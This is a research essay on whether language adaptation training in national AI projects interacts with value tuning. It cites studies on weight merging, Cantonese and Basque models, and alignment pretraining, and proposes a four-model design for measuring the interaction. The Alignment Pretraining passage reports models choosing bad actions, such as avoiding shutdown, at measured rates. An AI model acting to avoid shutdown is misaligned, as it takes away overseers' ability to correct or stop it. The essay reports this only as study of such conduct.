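Sainz and colleagues tested something close to this. They trained one untuned Llama on Basque text and then on instructions, and another on both at once. The two performed about equally well, so a separate language stage apparently didn't harm the later instruction tuning. Both did worse than models that started from Meta's tuned version. Adding instructions to the Basque text also helped those tuned models keep their skills, and Basque speakers rated them nearly 100 points higher on a scale like the one used for chess players.

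A developer can even add the tuning without training. The method in *Chat Vector* (2023) subtracts the weights of an untuned model from those of its tuned version and adds the difference to a copy that has been through language training:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{language}} + (\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

For example, if tuning raised one weight from 0.30 to 0.32 and language training raised it from 0.30 to 0.37, the new model gets 0.39. This assumes the two changes don't interfere, which a developer has to check. According to *BYOL* (2026), a paper on adding languages to existing models, merging helps preserve behaviour on bias and toxicity that the original model learned in English, but is unlikely to guarantee safety in other languages.

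*CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters and reported scores from several stages. The language training used only 784 million tokens, about a fifth of them English. This training raised the untuned 30-billion-parameter model's score from 67.69 to 68.47 on HKCanto-Eval, a benchmark that combines general knowledge with questions about Hong Kong. Adding the chat vector raised the score to 74.36.

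The problems began at the next stage, supervised fine-tuning. Nobody had collected Cantonese examples of step-by-step reasoning, so Cheng and colleagues had to use machine translations. Training on this limited data cut the larger model's written reasoning to about a tenth of its former length and lowered its scores. DPO recovered part of the loss. Reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and for reasoning in Cantonese, then brought the model to 73.16, within 1.20 points of the merged version.

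In this project, fine-tuning on a small dataset did more harm than the Cantonese training. But the scores can't show whether the Cantonese training had made the model easier to harm this way, because Cheng and colleagues didn't give the same fine-tuning to a Qwen model without it.

### A fixed allowance for lost ability

Language training could limit value tuning even if neither affects the other, because both can lower general ability. Suppose a developer refuses to release a model that has lost more than 8 points of general ability. If language training lowers ability by 6 points, value tuning can lower it by at most 2 more.

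Whether this matters depends on the tuning data. The full set of harmlessness pairs that Kim and colleagues used on Llama 3.1 8B would have exceeded the allowance, but the twentieth they selected would have fit. If tuning works the same way for contested values as for harmlessness, careful selection would usually keep it within the allowance.

The developer also chooses how much loss of ability to allow, and can change that limit. A government that cares most about values can tune those first and accept weaker Khmer or Hindi. It may not see language training as a loss. Krikri, a Greek model, gained far more ability in Greek than it lost in English, and a ministry that looks at both will probably feel it can accept some further loss from value tuning.

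Lost ability can sometimes be regained through further training. For the 30-billion-parameter model, Cheng and colleagues used 199 hours of chip time on the language run, 115 on DPO and 1,256 on the reinforcement learning that repaired the damage. The language run used a different kind of chip, so its hours aren't strictly comparable with the others. A poor country might be able to afford the value tuning but not the repair. Money would then be the constraint, but only if the tuning had done enough damage to need repairing.

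### Putting values into pretraining

The most serious argument for a link between language training and value change is that small datasets can't change values deeply. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes interventions of increasing strength. If none of the weaker ones moves a value far enough, the value counts as "pre-train locked", and the developer must continue pretraining on a specially selected corpus. Similarly, Agarwal and colleagues attribute the American leanings of Indian models to a shortage of culturally grounded pretraining text.

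But the method in *Do LLMs Have Values?* selects text for the values it contains rather than to teach a language, as national projects do. It places each document on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's map of human values, keeps documents near the desired position and reduces the number that reinforce the unwanted one. A corpus selected this way could be in English and might be much smaller than a language corpus.

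For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens, and varied what the text said about AI systems. In one version, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic articles, stories and textbook chapters in which an AI is tempted to do something bad, such as avoid shutdown, but behaves well. They then had each model choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios.

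The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the added text chose it 9% of the time. On scenarios that had no documents written for them, the added text lowered the rate from 40% to 6%. The difference remained after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. After both stages, with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model chose the bad action in 34% of cases and the other model in 9%.

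Most of the benefit didn't require building a model from scratch. Tice and colleagues also trained the ordinary model on 500 million tokens of the synthetic documents, mixed with an equal amount of its earlier training text. After the same tuning, it chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. AI Singapore used 200 billion tokens for language training in 2025, 400 times the 500 million synthetic tokens in this run.

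The finished models averaged 45% to 47% on seven ability tests, compared with 49% for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues call the drop minimal and describe MMLU scores as largely unchanged, but the two versions that received the documents late fell from 53% to 47% on MMLU. Each version was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

That result only partly supports the need for pretraining. The added text had a lasting effect, but so did far less text than language training uses, and the effect depended on the text's content. Tice and colleagues tested good conduct by an AI, which may be easier to instil than a contested view on divorce. Their test used choices between two written options, which provide little evidence about longer conversations.

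Deeper training can reduce a model's ability much more. Before pretraining SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, its developers rewrote risky web pages, turning the worst into refusals and educational articles. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Native Safety Travel?* that after ordinary safety tuning, SafeLM averaged only 27.42% on three tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. It kept most of its safety, however, after further training on school mathematics.

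They then transferred this durability to SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size. SmolLM2 wrote answers to prompts from SafeLM's training material and learned to match the probabilities SafeLM assigned to each next token. The resulting model scored 48.20% on the three ability tests. After the mathematics training, the success rate of attacks on its safety rose by 5.00 points, compared with 11.58 for a version that had only ordinary safety tuning.

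Shang and colleagues used the same small teacher for Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. If the method also works for national values, a country could pay for a small, badly performing model once and use it to train better ones. So far the evidence covers only safety, and mostly very small models.

### When a little tuning beats a lot of text

Results from larger models are less favorable to values learned from documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used models of up to 110 billion parameters and an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI could follow a charter that shares work fairly or pick the cheapest crew. They trained the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, gave it general instruction tuning, and then showed it 8,192 assignments in which the crew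 required by the charter was also the cheapest.

When the two principles later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Baines and colleagues then repeated the last stage but replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the fair one. The rate fell to 13%. The paper gives two figures for the length of those examples, 45,000 and 80,000 tokens, and the documents were thousands of times longer. In ordinary conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

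The documents did help with rules that the assignments never demonstrated. GLM-4.5-Air followed two such rules 53% of the time with the documents about the charter and 19% without them. When the researchers removed worked examples of those rules from the documents and left only descriptions, the benefit shrank.

Here a tiny tuning set outweighed the text, which is some evidence against the claim that only pretraining-scale text can change values. It doesn't refute the claim, because the charter was fictional and the model had learned it recently, while a model's views on religion may rest on trillions of tokens. Baines and colleagues also ran most conditions only once. Still, the result is consistent with earlier research, reported by Czolgowski and Iyasele, that tuning has a decisive influence on the worldview a model expresses.

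### Starting from a model that already knows the language

All three arguments depend on the country needing heavy language training. That was usually true when Llama 2 was the obvious starting point. Cheng and colleagues note that open models such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 now cover many languages by default. A developer who is satisfied with a base model's Indonesian or Greek can tune its values directly, with no loss from language training to compete or interact with the value tuning.

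When a project does train further on the language, a stronger base model may lose less, as Llama 3.1 did in Basque, but it may also gain less. The untuned 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 already scored higher than the Cantonese-trained 8-billion-parameter version in four of the benchmark's five categories, and training it on Cantonese raised its score by less than a point. A higher learning rate made it fit the Cantonese text better but left its benchmark score slightly lower than before training.

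This reply is weaker for languages with little written text. Cheng and colleagues say no open model produces colloquial Cantonese, although about 85 million people speak it. Their merged models solved a mathematics problem correctly, but the smaller one reasoned in Simplified Chinese and the larger one shifted to constructions shared with Mandarin. A government adapting a model to such a language may have to do both language training and value tuning, so it needs to know whether they interact.

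### Four models and one subtraction

To find out, a developer would make four models from the same base and give them the same tests of general ability. The scores here are invented.

| Model | Score if the costs simply add up | Score if they interact |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 80 | 80 |
| Language training only | 74 | 74 |
| Value tuning only | 79 | 79 |
| Both | 73 | 68 |

Call the scores $A_0$, $A_L$, $A_V$ and $A_{LV}$. The interaction is the joint loss minus the two separate losses:

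$$I = (A_0 - A_{LV}) - (A_0 - A_L) - (A_0 - A_V) = A_L + A_V - A_0 - A_{LV}$$

In the middle column, language training lowers the score by 6 points, value tuning lowers it by 1, and the two together lower it by 7, so the interaction is 0. In the right-hand column, the two together lower it by 12, so the interaction is 5. Here, value tuning lowers the base model's score by 1 point but the language-trained model's by 6. The interaction can also be negative, for instance if value tuning restores a skill that language training had suppressed.

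Testing only the finished model can't separate the losses from language training and value tuning. A fall from 80 to 73 could come from 6 points for language and 1 for values, from the reverse, or from 2 for language, none for values and 5 for an interaction between them. Adding a test after language training isolates the language loss but leaves the effects of value tuning and the interaction combined. If the scores are 80, 74 and 68, the last 6 points could be the loss this value tuning would cause in any model, or a loss of 1 plus an interaction of 5. Separating these requires a model given only the value tuning, which national projects have the least reason to build because nobody intends to release it.

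The second-order formula for damage to old abilities shows where an interaction could come from. If language training changes the weights by $\Delta_L$ and value tuning by $\Delta_V$, the combined damage is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_L+\Delta_V)^{\top}H(\Delta_L+\Delta_V) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_L^{\top}H\Delta_L + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_V^{\top}H\Delta_V + \Delta_L^{\top}H\Delta_V$$

The last term is the interaction. It is zero if the two changes affect unrelated directions, and positive if both push the model the same way along directions that matter for its old abilities. Its size can't exceed $2\sqrt{D_L D_V}$, where $D_L$ and $D_V$ are the separate damages. If the test points lost were proportional to this damage, losses of 6 and 1 points would allow an interaction of up to about 4.9 points. So value tuning that does little damage on its own could in principle do much more after language training,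 but only if the two changes pointed almost exactly the same way. The approximation also becomes inaccurate when training changes the weights a lot.

Small interactions are hard to detect because they are calculated from four scores, each with some error. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that gets 75% right has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the four errors are independent, the standard error of the interaction is about 2.7 points, so an interaction of 5 points could be noise. Giving all four models the same questions reduces the error, but differences between training runs increase it. A serious test would therefore need several training runs for each kind of model.

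The developer also has to specify whether the fourth model gets language training or value tuning first. Li and Lee's results suggest that the order would change the outcome, so the best design includes both orders.

### Measuring the value change as well

A low loss of ability means nothing if the values barely moved. The same four models therefore need a second score, such as the share of answers that take the intended position on questions the tuning didn't include. Call it $v$. The comparison that matters is

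$$(v_{LV} - v_L) - (v_V - v_0)$$

which is the change that tuning achieves in the language-trained model minus the change it achieves in the base.

Suppose the base model takes the intended position in 10% of its answers and the language-trained model in 12%, and value tuning raises the base model to 80%. If it raises the language-trained model to 82%, both have changed by 70 points, and language training made no difference. If it raises the language-trained model only to 40%, the change is 28 points instead of 70, and language training limited value change even if the interaction in ability was exactly zero. Language training could also make value tuning more effective, since a model trained on more Hindi text might be easier to move towards Indian opinion.

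One tuning run per model isn't enough to find a limit. The developer should repeat the tuning at several strengths and compare the models at the same $v$. If ability falls slowly as $v$ rises, the developer can change values a lot without losing much ability. If ability drops suddenly beyond some point, and does so at a lower $v$ in the language-trained model, then the argument for a link would be right for that model and that position.

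### The closest existing comparison

No published study appears to have trained all four models, tuned on contested values, and reported both scores. Li and Lee tested the untuned Llama, the tuned one, and the tuned one after training on Chinese, but not an untuned Llama trained on Chinese. Sainz and colleagues compared 18 combinations of starting models and training data, but they studied instruction tuning, not preference tuning.

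Cheng and colleagues report results for all four models, with Alibaba's own tuning in place of value tuning. They don't calculate an interaction, but readers can calculate one from the benchmark averages alone. For the smaller model, two of the four averages follow from the percentage gains they report.

| HKCanto-Eval average | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | Qwen3, 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
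| Base | about 63.1 | 67.69 |
| Cantonese training only | about 65.1 | 68.47 |
| Alibaba's tuning only | about 67.4 | about 76.3 |
| Both, by adding weights | 69.51 | 74.36 |
| Interaction | about −0.1 | about 2.7 |

In the smaller model, language training added about 2 points whether or not the model had Alibaba's tuning. In the larger one, it added 0.8 points to the untuned version and lowered the tuned one by 1.9.

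Part of that interaction may be a formatting failure. The larger model's biggest loss was on English MMLU, where about 4% of its answers had trouble ending. Cheng and colleagues also combined the changes arithmetically, and tuning the model after language training might have avoided the problem. Because the benchmark measures knowledge of Hong Kong as well as general ability, the comparison can't settle anything about values. It does show that two models from the same family can give different results, and that the larger one isn't always safer.

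### What builders and outsiders should expect

A builder should first test the base model in the local language, because it may not need language training. If it does, the value tuning should come afterwards, and the builder should check the model's positions again after every later stage. In the trading experiment, 2% of the examples in an ordinary task were enough to reverse a principle that the model still endorsed in conversation. The builder should therefore test the model's behavior as well as its stated values.

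Saving a copy of the model from each stage costs little more than storage. Training a values-only model costs more, but value tuning can take only minutes, as it did for Czolgowski and Iyasele. For a project that has already paid for billions of tokens of language training, a values-only model is a cheap way to find out which stage caused the damage.

Outsiders who hope that a government will damage its own model by bending the model's answers have less reason for confidence. The competence lost in language training can't deter a government from changing values, because the government loses it even if it leaves the values alone. Only the extra loss from value tuning, including any interaction with language training, can deter it. In the invented example, that extra loss is 1 point without an interaction and 6 with one. The real value tuning by Chen and colleagues barely reduced general competence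 on average.

Even a loss of 6 points might not stop a determined government. It could choose better training pairs, pay to repair the damage or accept a model that is worse at mathematics. It could also use the altered model for questions about politics and religion and send everything else to the original. Losses hidden by averages, such as the drop in safety in Chen and colleagues' larger model, would harm users before they caused problems for the ministry.
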